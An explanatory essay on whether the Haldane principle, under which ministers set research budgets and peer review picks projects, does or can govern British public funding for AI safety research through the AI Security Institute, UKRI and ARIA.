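# Public funding for AI safety research: can governments set the budget and leave the choice of projects to peer review?

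## What does the Haldane principle leave to ministers, and what to researchers?

Under the Haldane principle, a rule of British research policy, ministers set the total budget for public research and its broad goals. Experts, usually other researchers working through peer review, judge the individual proposals without ministers' involvement. The principle is named after Richard Burdon Haldane, a politician and lawyer who chaired a committee on the machinery of government in 1918. Governments now also pay for research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), and it is far from clear that the same division can work there. A goal as broad as "safer AI" leaves nearly everything open, but a minister who decides to fund one particular way of checking an AI system's reasoning may also be choosing the research groups, if only a handful work on it.

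A strategic decision sets how much to spend in total and on which broad fields or goals. A project decision, or tactical decision, determines which individual proposals receive money. In peer review, other researchers with relevant expertise assess a proposal. Typically, a funder sends each application to a few specialists for written comments, and a panel then ranks the applications.

Funders also differ in how much they fix before anyone applies. In applicant-led funding, which the research councils call responsive mode, researchers choose the subject themselves. In a targeted call, the funder chooses the subject and invites proposals on it. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Government Response to the House of Lords Science & Technology Select Committee* (2010) points out that some schemes combine both and that a programme's direction may be set only at a high level.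 It also refers to two studies of how often other researchers cited the resulting work. At the Natural Environment Research Council, applicant-led projects scored 1.93 and directed programmes 1.84; at the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the scores were 1.62 and 1.65. Citations measure attention from other researchers rather than usefulness to whoever set the priority, but these figures give little support to the fear that directed funding produces weaker science.

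AI safety research studies how to prevent harm from AI systems, including harm from their misuse, their failure and the loss of human control over them. One example is testing whether a model will help someone break into a computer network. Alignment research is the part of the field that aims to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. Such work often starts from a research agenda, a written list of the problems that a funder or group thinks worth solving. The list is usually based on a view of what will go wrong and what could prevent it.

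### The report of 1918

The Ministry of Reconstruction's *Report of the Machinery of government committee* (1918) covered research as one subject among many in a review of the whole structure of central government. The physicist Richard Jones, who sat on the governing board of one of the research councils, reread the report for *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle*, a post on the blog Soft Machines. He found that by "research" Haldane mostly meant what people would now call the evidence base for policy.

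Haldane's committee distinguished research that serves a particular department from research for general use, and later governments have relied on that distinction. The committee wanted departments to keep control of their own research. In a speech, the historian Lord Hennessy picked out the key phrase about research for general use, which should "operate without close or habitual reference to the administrative requirements of any Department" (Hennessy, 2015, *Debate on the Haldane Principle*).

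The committee's model for general research was the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, set up by the government in 1915. A minister was responsible to Parliament for the money, and an advisory council of a few eminent scientists vouched for the scientific and technical soundness of each proposal. The committee recommended a similar arrangement for medical research, and the Medical Research Council grew out of it. Jones noted that the report's examples were practical, such as deaths from TNT poisoning and the preservation of fish.

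Haldane's report includes expert assessment of proposals and some distance from departments, but it does not exclude ministers. Fundermental (2016), a blog on research funding, quoted a passage in which Haldane's committee welcomed advisory bodies only if they did not "impair the full responsibility of minister to parliament". At the time, three politicians sat on the committee that ran public medical research. Science in Parliament (2013) pointed out that Haldane's report proposed no change to that.

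### Hailsham's principle and Edgerton's objection

The phrase "Haldane principle", in its research sense, entered politics in the 1960s as a way to attack the Labour Party. Quintin Hogg (Lord Hailsham) was responsible for the research councils in the Conservative governments of 1957 to 1964. Labour won the 1964 election, created a Ministry of Technology, and began breaking up the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research (DSIR). The minister who introduced the bill told the Commons that the DSIR's functions would go to government departments and other bodies (Hansard, 1964). Hailsham called the new ministry a retrograde step. He said that since 1915 everyone had taken it as axiomatic that responsibility for industrial research was better exercised "through an independent council of industrialists, scientists and other eminent persons" than by a department.

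That is a claim about which institution should hold the money, not about peer review or individual proposals. Even so, the label was familiar enough by January 1965 that an MP could describe two new research councils as "both dedicated to the Haldane principle" (Hansard, 1965) and expect the House to know what he meant.

David Edgerton, a historian of science and technology, based his case against the principle on this chronology. His paper *The 'Haldane Principle' and other invented traditions in science policy* notes that Sir Harry Melville, the civil servant who ran the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, published a full account of the department in 1962 without mentioning a Haldane principle. Edgerton then searched the parliamentary record, *Nature* and the JSTOR archive of scholarly journals. In texts from before the 1960s, he found two unrelated principles under that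 name. One concerned the grouping of government departments by function and does come from the 1918 report. The other was a scientific idea of Haldane's nephew, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane.

The meaning of the Haldane principle also varied from the start. In February 1964 the Labour MP Austen Albu mocked the Conservatives for discovering a principle that all research in support of government policy had to be done in independent establishments. Ten months later, Hailsham's version of the principle was about independent councils. Neither version matches the modern rule about research proposals.

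Edgerton also argues that most research the British state paid for in the twentieth century, including radar and the early work on the atomic bomb, took place outside the research councils, and that no single principle governed it. In a later essay, he wrote that Haldane knew departments did most research and wanted some research to be done semi-independently alongside theirs, under a different kind of control.

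People who run British science have largely conceded that the Haldane principle does not appear in the 1918 report. Sir Mark Walport headed UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which contains the seven research councils, the university funder Research England and the business funder Innovate UK. Walport (2018), in *Delivering the lessons of Haldane*, called the principle's absence from the report well known. Hennessy accepted this too and was untroubled by it. He thought an invented tradition lasts only if it reflects a real state of mind, and that this one had served the country well. He told the science minister Greg Clark that the principle had "a very useful squishiness", which let governments run something like a command economy for some purposes alongside a free market in ideas.

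If Edgerton is right, the principle lacks the authority of a long history, and so cannot be assumed to cover all public research. Still, Britain did have research councils at some distance from government departments, and Edgerton himself described a powerful sense of how far government ought to go in education and in research outside departments. Central funding without central control was seen as the mark of a free society, though he added that this "did not mean scientists were in charge."

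The history does not justify keeping ministers away from projects today, so defenders have to argue for that on its merits. Edgerton (2018), in *Haldane principle's centenary is a good time to bury its myth*, similarly asked for stronger defences of academic freedom. Jones offered one in an earlier post on Soft Machines, drawing on the economist Joseph Schumpeter. On this view, democracies work better when they keep some parts of government away from the daily contest for votes, as Britain does with its courts and with interest rates. Politicians want announcements that make headlines, while research takes years and requires expertise they lack.

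The argument is a good one, but it does not establish who should hold the power that ministers give up. Jones distinguished two answers that people confuse. Either a small board of experts decides, much as the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates, or the wider research community decides through peer review. The second answer has a strong form, in which nobody outside science should steer it at all, and a weak form, in which peer review decides on proposals but politicians may set strategy. Recent British governments have held the weak form, under which ministers' power depends on what counts as strategy.

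### The call to abandon it

In 2009 a committee of MPs put that problem to the government directly. The Labour minister John Denham had given the official version of the principle in April 2008: researchers were best placed to determine detailed priorities, the government's role was to set the over-arching strategy, and the research councils were "guardians of the independence of science". Edgerton wrote that even Elena Ceaușescu, the wife of Romania's communist dictator, could have accepted the claim about researchers. The jibe has a point, since a state that fixes the strategy tightly enough gives up very little control when it leaves the details to researchers.

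*Putting Science and Engineering at the Heart of Government Policy* (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, 2009) sets out the conclusions of a July 2009 report by the Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee, alongside the government's reply. The MPs accepted the first two elements of Denham's formula but rejected the third, because they held that guarding the independence of science was a job for learned societies, universities and individual academics. They also complained that nobody had explained how researchers' detailed decisions and the government's strategy fit together. For example, that year's Budget required the research councils to find savings and move the money to new priorities, which the MPs judged to be "somewhere in between" dictating detailed decisions and setting over-arching strategy.

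The committee also argued that the government could not hand out money purely on excellence and use science to revive regional economies at the same time. Denham's department had refused to show the committee, even in confidence, the letters notifying each council of its budget, so the committee could not rule out improper pressure. It recommended a new framework to replace the principle, "however it is understood", and wanted the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, to draw it up. At the launch, the committee's chairman, Phil Willis, called the principle "dead and out of date", according to Newman (2009), in *Abandon ‘out-of-date’ Haldane principle on research priorities*. His colleague Evan Harris called the arrangement a "fudge" that let the government pretend it was not influencing research spending.

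The government refused in October, saying that the principle "remains the correct basis" for allocating research money. It would not even map its relationships with the bodies it funded. It replied that the councils had discussed the amount of the savings with the department, chosen for themselves where to cut, and then consulted researchers on how to spend the £106 million they freed.

That may all be accurate, but it does not answer the complaint. Although no minister picked a project, the government had initiated an exercise that moved money from some work to other work, and the councils had freedom only within that exercise. The MPs had identified a type of decision that falls between detailed priorities and over-arching strategy, which Denham's formula did not cover.

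### Willetts's spectrum

The next government tried to supply one. In October 2010, David Willetts, science minister in the coalition that had taken office that May, acknowledged that the principle's meaning had been uncertain (Willetts, 2010) and promised a fuller statement with the consent of the research community. He delivered it to Parliament on 20 December (Willetts, 2010), and it is still the most detailed official account of who decides what.

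| Decision | Who takes it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size of the science and research budget, and its division between the research councils, the national academies and university research funding | Ministers | They take outside advice |
| National priorities, such as ageing, energy supply or climate change | Ministers may ask the councils to consider how to contribute | The request must not crowd out the councils' other work, and the councils choose the projects and people |
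| Large facilities and international research treaties | Ministers, who approve the business case | Advice from the councils; excellence counts, wherever in the country it is |
| How one council divides its own allocation | The council | "Not a decision for Ministers" |
| Which projects and which researchers receive money | Researchers, through peer review | Ministers have no input |

The top and bottom rows are clear. A minister may halve a research council's budget but may not strike out a single grant. The middle rows required new drafting, and they are in tension. A minister has no say in how a council sets priorities within its allocation, yet may ask it to attend to the minister's own priorities. These rules are consistent only if the council is free to refuse. Since the same ministers decide its next allocation, the council has an obvious reason to treat a request as more than a request.

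Willetts also set no limit on how narrow a priority may be. His three examples are so broad that thousands of quite different projects could fit them, which gives the council a real choice. If a minister named one technique for storing electricity instead of energy supply as a whole, the request would fit the wording just as well, and the council would still pick "the specific projects and people", but from far fewer options. The rule protects researchers' freedom only to the extent that ministers choose to keep priorities broad.

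Willetts also limited the principle to money that the government spends through the research councils and the national academies. He excluded departments' budgets for research that supports their own policies, much as Haldane's committee had left such research under departments' control. The exclusion matters for AI because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department.

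Several speakers at a 2015 debate observed that the Haldane principle governs a fairly small share of British research spending (summarised in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Is the Haldane Principle fit for purpose in the 21st Century?*, 2015). Some blamed Lord Rothschild's reforms of the 1970s, which made departments customers who commissioned research under contract, and moved money from the research councils to departments that had no comparable rule. Jane Elliott, then head of the Economic and Social Research Council, asked at the debate what ministers should do in the "grey area" between individual grants and the really big projects. She took it as settled that ministers had no place in decisions about individual grants but were needed in those about the biggest projects.

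Willetts suggested a partial answer for regional policy. If ministers wanted research councils to help particular regions, they should give the councils a separate budget for it and let them award the ordinary budget on the basis of excellence. One advantage is that a separate budget makes the political choice visible, as the MPs had wanted in 2009.

### Two disputes in the middle

Within months of the statement, its middle rows caused a public quarrel. The Arts and Humanities Research Council wrote in its plan for 2011 to 2015 that its programme on communities could contribute to the "Big Society", Prime Minister David Cameron's slogan for handing work from the state to volunteers and local groups. In March 2011 the *Observer* reported that the council had agreed to this under government pressure, as part of its budget deal. The council flatly denied this and pointed out that its work on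 communities predated the coalition government. Thousands of academics signed a petition against the wording, and in June more than forty members of the council's college of peer reviewers resigned.

Both sides could cite Willetts's statement, which invited councils to contribute to government aims. The council had acted within it if it had offered its existing programme as such a contribution, but ministers had gone beyond it if they had made the money depend on one. Nobody alleged that a minister had chosen a project, so the clearest part of the principle, that ministers should not choose projects, could not settle the dispute. The academics objected to the kind of priority. Ageing and climate change would be national concerns under any party, but the Big Society was one party's campaign theme, and Willetts had not distinguished between the two kinds.

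The second dispute concerned buildings and equipment. From 2010 the government kept about £1.5 billion of capital spending outside the protected science budget and allocated it directly. Such money had previously gone through the research councils. Willetts defended the practice in Times Higher Education's *Outside the ring-fence, beyond Haldane, the big bucks should stop* (2013). He said the Haldane principle applied "by and large" inside the protected budget, but that governments "do legitimately decide" on large capital and technology spending, with advice from the research councils and others. The directly allocated money included £145 million for computing infrastructure and £50 million for a National Graphene Institute at the University of Manchester. In the same month he set out plans to spread a further £600 million over "eight great technologies", including big data, robotics and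 synthetic biology.

His own statement of 2010 supported him up to a point, since it gave ministers the approval of large facilities. It is harder to square with the choice of Manchester. In a discussion under his post on the 2017 bill, Jones sorted such cases by how far ministers had gone:

- The eight great technologies were *influence*. Nobody instructed the councils to follow the list, though a prudent council would relabel some of its work to match.
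- A national programme on quantum technology was *steering*. The idea and the extra money came from outside the councils, which then used experts and peer review to decide where the centres should be and which groups should join.
- The graphene institute was *directing*. The government decided that there should be a new institute and also that Manchester should have it.

Jones thought that the graphene decision broke the principle even in the weak form that the government professed, but that it did little damage. The physicists who had won a Nobel Prize for their work on graphene were at Manchester, and he found it hard to imagine a review panel choosing anywhere else. That is a fair defence of the outcome, but it also shows how a strategic decision can determine which project gets funded. Once ministers had settled on graphene, there were so few plausible winners that peer review would have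 had almost nothing to decide. Jones worried much more about a government that forbade whole areas of research, and he named climate science in the United States as a field at risk.

By the end of 2014 ministers had begun to describe the principle differently. In a document on science capital that Jones quoted, the government committed itself to a Haldane principle that "recognises the legitimate role of Ministers" in large, long-term investments. It was using the name to justify ministers' decisions, whereas Hailsham had used it fifty years earlier to keep a ministry away from research.

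### What the Act of 2017 requires

Until 2017, all of this rested on statements, habit and the research councils' royal charters. That year's Higher Education and Research Act merged the councils into UKRI. The bill as first drafted did not mention the Haldane principle, and it allowed the Secretary of State to give UKRI binding directions about how to allocate or spend its grants. It also abolished the charters, which in Jones's view had given the councils' boards more independence than Haldane proposed. After protests in the House of Lords, the government agreed to write the principle into the law, where it became section 103.

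Under that section the Secretary of State "must have regard to" the Haldane principle when deciding whether to make a grant to UKRI, setting the grant's terms, or giving UKRI a direction. In English law, having regard to something means considering it properly. A minister could therefore be challenged in court for ignoring the principle, but probably not for weighing it and then, for stated reasons, giving more weight to something else. The duty applies where the grant or direction concerns the work of the research councils, but not that of Research England, which gives universities block grants. The minister must also consider any advice from UKRI on the allocation of funding, and the need for a reasonable balance between the research councils and Research England.

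Under Parliament's definition of the Haldane principle, decisions on research proposals are best made after an evaluation of their "quality and likely impact". Willetts had put peer review at the centre in December 2010, but the Act mentions it only as an example of such an evaluation ("such as a peer review process"). A funder could therefore claim to satisfy the definition by relying on a single expert's careful assessment, or on a panel that included people from outside research.

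The other, less obvious change is in who decides. Willetts wrote that "researchers themselves" should take these decisions and that ministers should have no input. The definition in the Act requires an evaluation before the decision but doesn't specify who then decides. Read literally, it would allow a minister to commission reviews of ten proposals, read the reviews, and pick a proposal. No government has claimed this power, and the ministerial statements of the previous decade all point the other way. But the rule that ministers do not choose projects is expressed most clearly in those statements, which any later minister can revise without asking Parliament.

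The definition does not address strategic decisions. It has no equivalent of Willetts's condition that priorities must not crowd out other work, and it does not limit how specific a priority may be. Ministers therefore had ample legal room when they took more control of UKRI's budget in 2025 and 2026. A direction to spend a fixed sum on a narrow problem is compatible with section 103, as long as the minister has considered the principle and someone evaluates the proposals.

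## Which public bodies pay for AI safety research in Britain, and does the principle bind them?

British public money for AI safety research comes mainly through three bodies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) employs researchers inside government and also gives grants to people outside it. UKRI funds research of every kind in universities, institutes and companies. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) hires experts as programme directors, who design research programmes and choose what to fund. Section 103, which tells ministers to have regard to the Haldane principle, applies only to money for UKRI's research councils, so it does not cover AISI, which the government created to study AI risk.

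Until July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funded all three. In the table, AISI's core budget and ARIA's budget come from DSIT's (2025) plans for the four financial years from April 2026 to March 2030. The other sums come from separate government announcements and from AISI's website.

| Money | Budget | Who sets it | Who chooses projects | Does section 103 apply? |
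|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's own research | £66m in 2025–26, then £60m a year, plus £120m from the October 2026 package | Ministers | AISI | No |
| AISI's grants | More than £15m by AISI's count | AISI, with outside partners for the largest fund | AISI, on its department's behalf | No |
| UKRI's work on AI | £1.6bn over four years, for AI of every kind | Ministers set UKRI's total and commission some of the work; UKRI allots the rest | The research councils, mostly through peer review | Yes, for the research councils' share |
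| ARIA | £1.22bn over four years, for all subjects | Ministers | Programme directors | No |

### The institute's budget and its department

AISI's budget was £66 million in 2025–26. DSIT planned to give it £60 million in each of the next four years, or £240 million in all, to "maintain current operations", in DSIT's words. As prices rise, a flat £60 million buys a little less research each year. Over the same period, DSIT planned to raise UKRI's annual budget by 13 per cent and to more than double ARIA's, from £184 million to £400 million.

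The £240 million came from the 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that it was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for getting economic benefit from AI. Ministers therefore set the budget for studying AI's risks as part of a plan to promote AI. The £2 billion also covered a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity for AI research and up to £500 million for a unit to support "national AI champions".

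On 24 October 2026, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for AISI (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money is for testing new AI systems, research and developing technical standards; the announcement does not list grants to outside researchers among its purposes. If the money is spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise AISI's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year.

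The £120 million was about a fifth of a package that Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put at around £600 million. Counting the whole package as AI safety research would overstate the total several times over, because much of the other money pays for defences that use AI rather than research into making AI systems safe. The biggest item, £165 million for biosecurity, includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen British resilience to biological threats, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the project up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Another £130 million goes to cyber defence.

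AISI's cash budget understates what the state gives it. AISI's *About* lists priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and access to leading companies' models before release. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) counted over 100 technical staff at AISI and more than 30 advanced models that it had tested. A university group with a research council grant for the same work would not necessarily have access to the models.

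AISI now answers to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would break up DSIT. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office along with AI strategy and the job of spreading AI through the public sector (fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*). Science and innovation went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (British Society for Immunology, *Government changes to science and research*). One secretary of state used to oversee both AISI and the general research budget, which now belong to different departments.

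AISI's website has been slow to reflect the change. Its footer still placed AISI in DSIT on 30 November 2026, when the site posted *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. Other official notices are consistent with the fact sheet. In September, the Cabinet Office announced a new vice-chair for the institute in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

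### How much leaves the institute as grants

AISI has run or led three grant schemes. They differ in size and in how much of the money is public.

The Systemic AI Safety Grants came first and support 20 projects on what may go wrong as AI spreads through systems such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with a total of £5 million according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Each grant is worth between £50,000 and £200,000, so the fund can pay for 25 to 100 projects. Universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world may apply.

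AISI's *Grants* sets out the Challenge Fund's procedure. An applicant sends a short expression of interest, and AISI draws up a shortlist within two to four weeks. A member of AISI's staff, called a research sponsor, then spends about two weeks helping each shortlisted applicant revise the full proposal. The decision follows within four weeks, so the process takes eight to ten weeks. AISI pays successful applicants monthly in arrears, as they report on agreed milestones.

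A research council's reviewers normally assess a finished proposal that they had no part in writing, whereas at the Challenge Fund AISI's own researchers work on the proposal before anyone decides whether to fund it. That probably makes the projects more useful to AISI, but it also makes it harder for AISI's staff to judge them impartially. The fund is a targeted call in which AISI prefers proposals in its priority areas but will consider others on safe and secure AI.

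The biggest scheme is The Alignment Project, which offers up to £1 million per project for alignment research. Its first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects. AISI shares the cost with other governments, companies and charities. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million and Microsoft also contributed, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). About a fifth of the fund's money therefore comes from OpenAI, which builds the kind of system under study.

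AISI says it can "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants. That total may well include partners' contributions, and AISI pays the grants out over more than one year, so the figure does not give an exact share of its budget. A rough upper limit is a little under a quarter, based on £15 million of the £66 million AISI had for 2025–26, but the real yearly share is probably well below that. AISI spends most of its money on its own staff and their work, and outside researchers who depend on its grants compete for a small part of it.

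### UKRI and ARIA

UKRI has a budget of £38.6 billion for the four years and has committed £1.6 billion of it directly to AI, or about £400 million a year. That is nearly seven times AISI's planned £60 million. A government announcement, *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, called AI the biggest single area of UKRI investment for the period.

That £1.6 billion covers all kinds of AI, however, with no separate figure for safety. The announcement's examples include a system that finds railway faults and a brain atlas that supports trials of treatments for degenerative diseases. Part of the sum pays for work that UKRI does on the government's behalf, so the research councils do not control all of it. UKRI also spends money on AI throughout the rest of its budget.

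UKRI may not be able to say in advance how much it will spend on AI safety, because in applicant-led funding the total depends on what researchers propose and how well their proposals do. If nobody suitable applies to study how AI systems deceive their overseers, the councils spend nothing on it that year. Officials might also disagree about what to count, since one might class a project on proving that software has no errors as AI safety and another might class it as computer science. A minister who wanted to guarantee a sum for safety would have to reserve it, which is the kind of strategic decision the principle allows.

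ARIA's £1.22 billion also covers all its subjects, including an AI safety programme called Safeguarded AI. The agency will receive £220 million in 2026–27, and DSIT said it would look for chances to increase ARIA's allocation each year.

ARIA and AISI are both young, rely on hired experts and sit outside UKRI, but their legal status is very different. ARIA is a separate body that Parliament created under an Act of 2022. It has its own board, and Parliament's auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, certifies the accounts in ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26*. AISI is part of DSIT. In the 2026–27 breakdown of planned spending that DSIT gave Parliament, ARIA had its own line of £220.0 million and AISI had none, so anyone tracing AISI's money has to use other documents.

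### What the Act covers

The *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* confirms the legal position in the table. It requires ministers to consider the Haldane principle only when they make a grant to UKRI for the research councils' work under section 101, or direct the use of such a grant under section 102.

A Challenge Fund grant meets none of these conditions. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of contracts, describes the fund as an initiative that AISI delivers "on behalf of DSIT". The money goes from the department to the researcher without passing through UKRI, so no minister makes a grant under section 101 or gives a direction under section 102. The same is true of AISI scientists' salaries and ARIA's funding. The break-up of DSIT does not affect this, because the Act refers to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department.

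So the legal duty depends on which body receives the money, not on the subject of the research. Suppose ministers want to spend £5 million on protecting AI models from manipulation. They must have regard to the Haldane principle before giving the money to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, but not before giving it to AISI, even if the same researchers submit the same proposals. A government could therefore avoid the duty by running the scheme inside a department.

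It would gain only a limited amount from this, because the duty is weak. The Act contains a much firmer rule, but that rule protects Research England's block grants to universities. Ministers may not frame the conditions of that money by reference to "particular courses of study or programmes of research". Parliament gave the research councils no such protection. Section 101 expressly lets a minister assign part of UKRI's grant to a named council, and UKRI must comply with any direction under section 102.

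Funding through UKRI is more open. The Secretary of State must publish the amount of each grant to UKRI and any part of it that the conditions assign to a particular council, so Parliament and researchers can see what ministers have favoured. Sections 101 to 103 do not require this for a departmental institute, and ministers publish AISI's budget by choice.

### Rothschild's case for a customer

Being outside section 103 is a fault only if the Haldane principle should apply, and there is a respectable argument that it should not. Lord Rothschild, who had run research for Shell, made that argument in 1971 as head of the Central Policy Review Staff, a small Cabinet Office unit that advised ministers. He accepted that basic research should stay with the research councils, but argued that applied research, which he defined by its practical aim, needed a customer and a contractor. The customer,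 normally a government department, would state the need and provide the money. The contractor, often a research council's laboratory, would do the work or explain why it could not.

Rothschild argued that scientists know best how to investigate a problem, but that even the most distinguished of them were less qualified to rank the nation's needs than the people responsible for meeting them. The government accepted most of this in 1972 and moved part of three research councils' budgets to departments.

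AISI fits this description of a customer's research well. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments could not make good policy on AI or regulate it without understanding it better. The institute's research was to inform policy and produce technical tools for regulators. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, recalled in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He added that Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with only four inspectors at first. He concluded that governments need institutions with "deep expertise" as well as laws.

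Much of AISI's work would also be awkward to put through peer review. When a company lets the institute examine a model before release, the government has a particular question, such as whether the model could help someone attack a power station, and needs the answer in time to influence the release. A funder that invited proposals from universities, sent them to reviewers and convened a panel would probably get its answer long after the model was in use. The company may also not want outsiders to see the model, and a detailed account of its weaknesses could help attackers.

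Accountability is another reason to keep AISI inside government. If AISI tested a model and missed a serious danger, Parliament would question the minister in charge, and it would be a weak defence to say that an independent panel had chosen which dangers to study. Haldane's committee wanted departments to control their own research for much the same reason. Someone can therefore defend the Haldane principle for general research and still think that AISI belongs inside government.

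Rothschild also insisted that customers be well informed, and wanted departments to have chief scientists to advise them on what research to commission. AISI is in a strong position here because its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Most departments that commission research have to rely much more on what their contractors tell them.

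### Where the customer model fails

Rothschild assumed that the customer could say what it wanted, which is true for some AI safety research. A security official can ask how much a given model helps a beginner to break into a network, and recognise a good answer. Alignment research rarely starts from such a definite question. A department may want assurance that AI systems more capable than their overseers will still act as people intend, but much of the scientific work is finding questions whose answers would help to provide that assurance. AISI's founding paper described AI as "a field that is highly uncertain".

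After 1972, the health departments had trouble specifying the biomedical research they wanted, and around 1980 they handed their share of the money back to the Medical Research Council. Officials could have the same trouble with alignment research, where the gap between what they need and what researchers study is at least as wide.

AISI has specialists inside government write the research questions. It publishes a research agenda and sets of open problems, and invites applicants to work on them. This deals with the official's ignorance, but it removes the separation between customer and contractor that Rothschild's scheme depended on. AISI decides what the government needs to know, does much of the research itself, selects the outside researchers and helps them write their proposals. No contractor is independent enough to tell the customer that it has asked the wrong question. If AISI's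 senior scientists share a mistaken view of how AI systems are likely to fail, the mistake can affect both its own projects and its grants.

AISI has partial safeguards. Its advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the Challenge Fund is open to other topics, so dissenters can apply. Rothschild proposed a more systematic remedy for contractors who saw something their customer had missed. They would add roughly a tenth to their charges to pay for research of their own choosing. A tenth of AISI's planned £60 million would provide £6 million a year for safety research that the government had not requested, which is more than the whole Challenge Fund.

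A customer of research can also dislike the answers, or prefer not to ask the question. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, he said that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". He presented this as a description of what the institute had always done, and said that his department dealt with bias through other programmes. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted a critic who thought the government had explicitly cut bias out of the institute's scope and risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed.

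Section 103 would not have prevented this, because the Act protects only the evaluation of proposals, and ruling a subject in or out is a strategic decision. But if a minister discouraged a research council from studying bias, a researcher could still apply for applicant-led funding to study it. AISI has no applicant-led budget, so a change in its remit more directly affects what it pays for. Other funders protect researchers on bias better than any legal duty on ministers does.

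The move to the Cabinet Office makes the problem of unwelcome findings worse, because that department also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service. The prime minister's office, which works alongside it, has a new AI Taskforce to promote AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". An AISI report that a widely used model was unsafe would embarrass colleagues who were installing it. AISI also depends on AI companies for early access to their models, and on OpenAI for part of the Alignment Project's money. Such ties can influence which studies seem worth doing even if everyone acts in good faith.

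Some incentives favour alarm rather than reassurance. Narayan told his audience on 12 October 2026 that the public had heard extraordinary predictions from AI companies and their employees, and that the government should take such warnings extremely seriously. Twelve days later the Treasury announced an extra £120 million for AISI. If AISI's budget grows when ministers are worried, it has some reason to keep them worried. Reviewers from outside government, with no stake in AISI's budget or in the adoption of AI, would be a check on the incentives to alarm and to reassure.

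The customer model is therefore persuasive for testing, where a department has a question, a deadline and a use for the answer. It is much weaker for alignment research, because a reliable method of making AI systems do as people intend would be useful to every developer and every government, and no single department is its natural customer. Under the distinction that Haldane's committee drew in 1918, alignment is research for general use, which belongs at a distance from departments. Britain nevertheless runs its main dedicated alignment fund from an institute inside the Cabinet Office, and section 103 would not prevent a minister there from personally picking the fund's projects.

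## What happened when ministers took a firmer hold on British research priorities?

Until 2026, UKRI divided its budget mainly by research council. Each council received a sum for its own disciplines and decided how to split it between researchers' own ideas and the government's priorities. Since April 2026, UKRI has divided the money by purpose, into what ministers call buckets. The reform covers every field of science, so it is a good test of how far the Haldane principle restrains ministers who want more say.

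### From councils to buckets

In October 2025, DSIT named three purposes for public research money: curiosity-driven research, government priorities and support for companies. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* gave the amounts in December and added a fourth category for what the other three share, such as training and large facilities.

| £ million | 2026–27 | 2029–30 | Four-year total | Change, first to last year |
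|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | 3,653 | 3,638 | 14,484 | −0.4% |
| – of which applicant-led grants | 815 | 866 | 3,338 | +6% |
| – of which block grants to English universities | 2,258 | 2,234 | 8,850 | −1% |
| Government and societal priorities | 1,924 | 2,176 | 8,320 | +13% |
| Support for innovative companies | 1,638 | 1,945 | 7,366 | +19% |
| Shared skills, institutes and facilities | 2,004 | 2,227 | 8,416 | +11% |
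| Total | 9,220 | 9,986 | 38,586 | +8% |

UKRI stopped announcing an overall settlement for each council, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025). It now gives figures by council only for applicant-led grants. Most of the money for priorities and companies goes to programmes that span the councils. The head of a research council leads each programme, with a board drawn from government departments, industry and universities. Charlotte Deane, head of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, is in charge of the £1.6 billion for AI.

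AI gains most from the change. Its funding from the priorities bucket rises from £143 million in 2026–27 to £397 million in 2029–30, or from 15 to 32 per cent of the bucket's spending on industrial sectors. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, which lobbies for research funding, could not tell how the sums for each sector were set (*Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, 2025).

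The reform also weakens the rule in Willetts's 2010 statement that each council divides its own allocation. The rule still stands, but UKRI now publishes council-by-council allocations only for applicant-led money, about £800 million a year out of more than £9 billion.

### How well is applicant-led money protected?

Responsive-mode grants, for which researchers apply, totalled £737 million in 2025–26. UKRI treats them as the direct predecessor of applicant-led funding, which is £815 million in 2026–27 and reaches £866 million by 2029–30. That is a cash rise of 17.5 per cent over four years, and inflation would have to average more than 4 per cent a year to cancel it. On this measure, ministers are right that they have protected applicant-led research in real terms.

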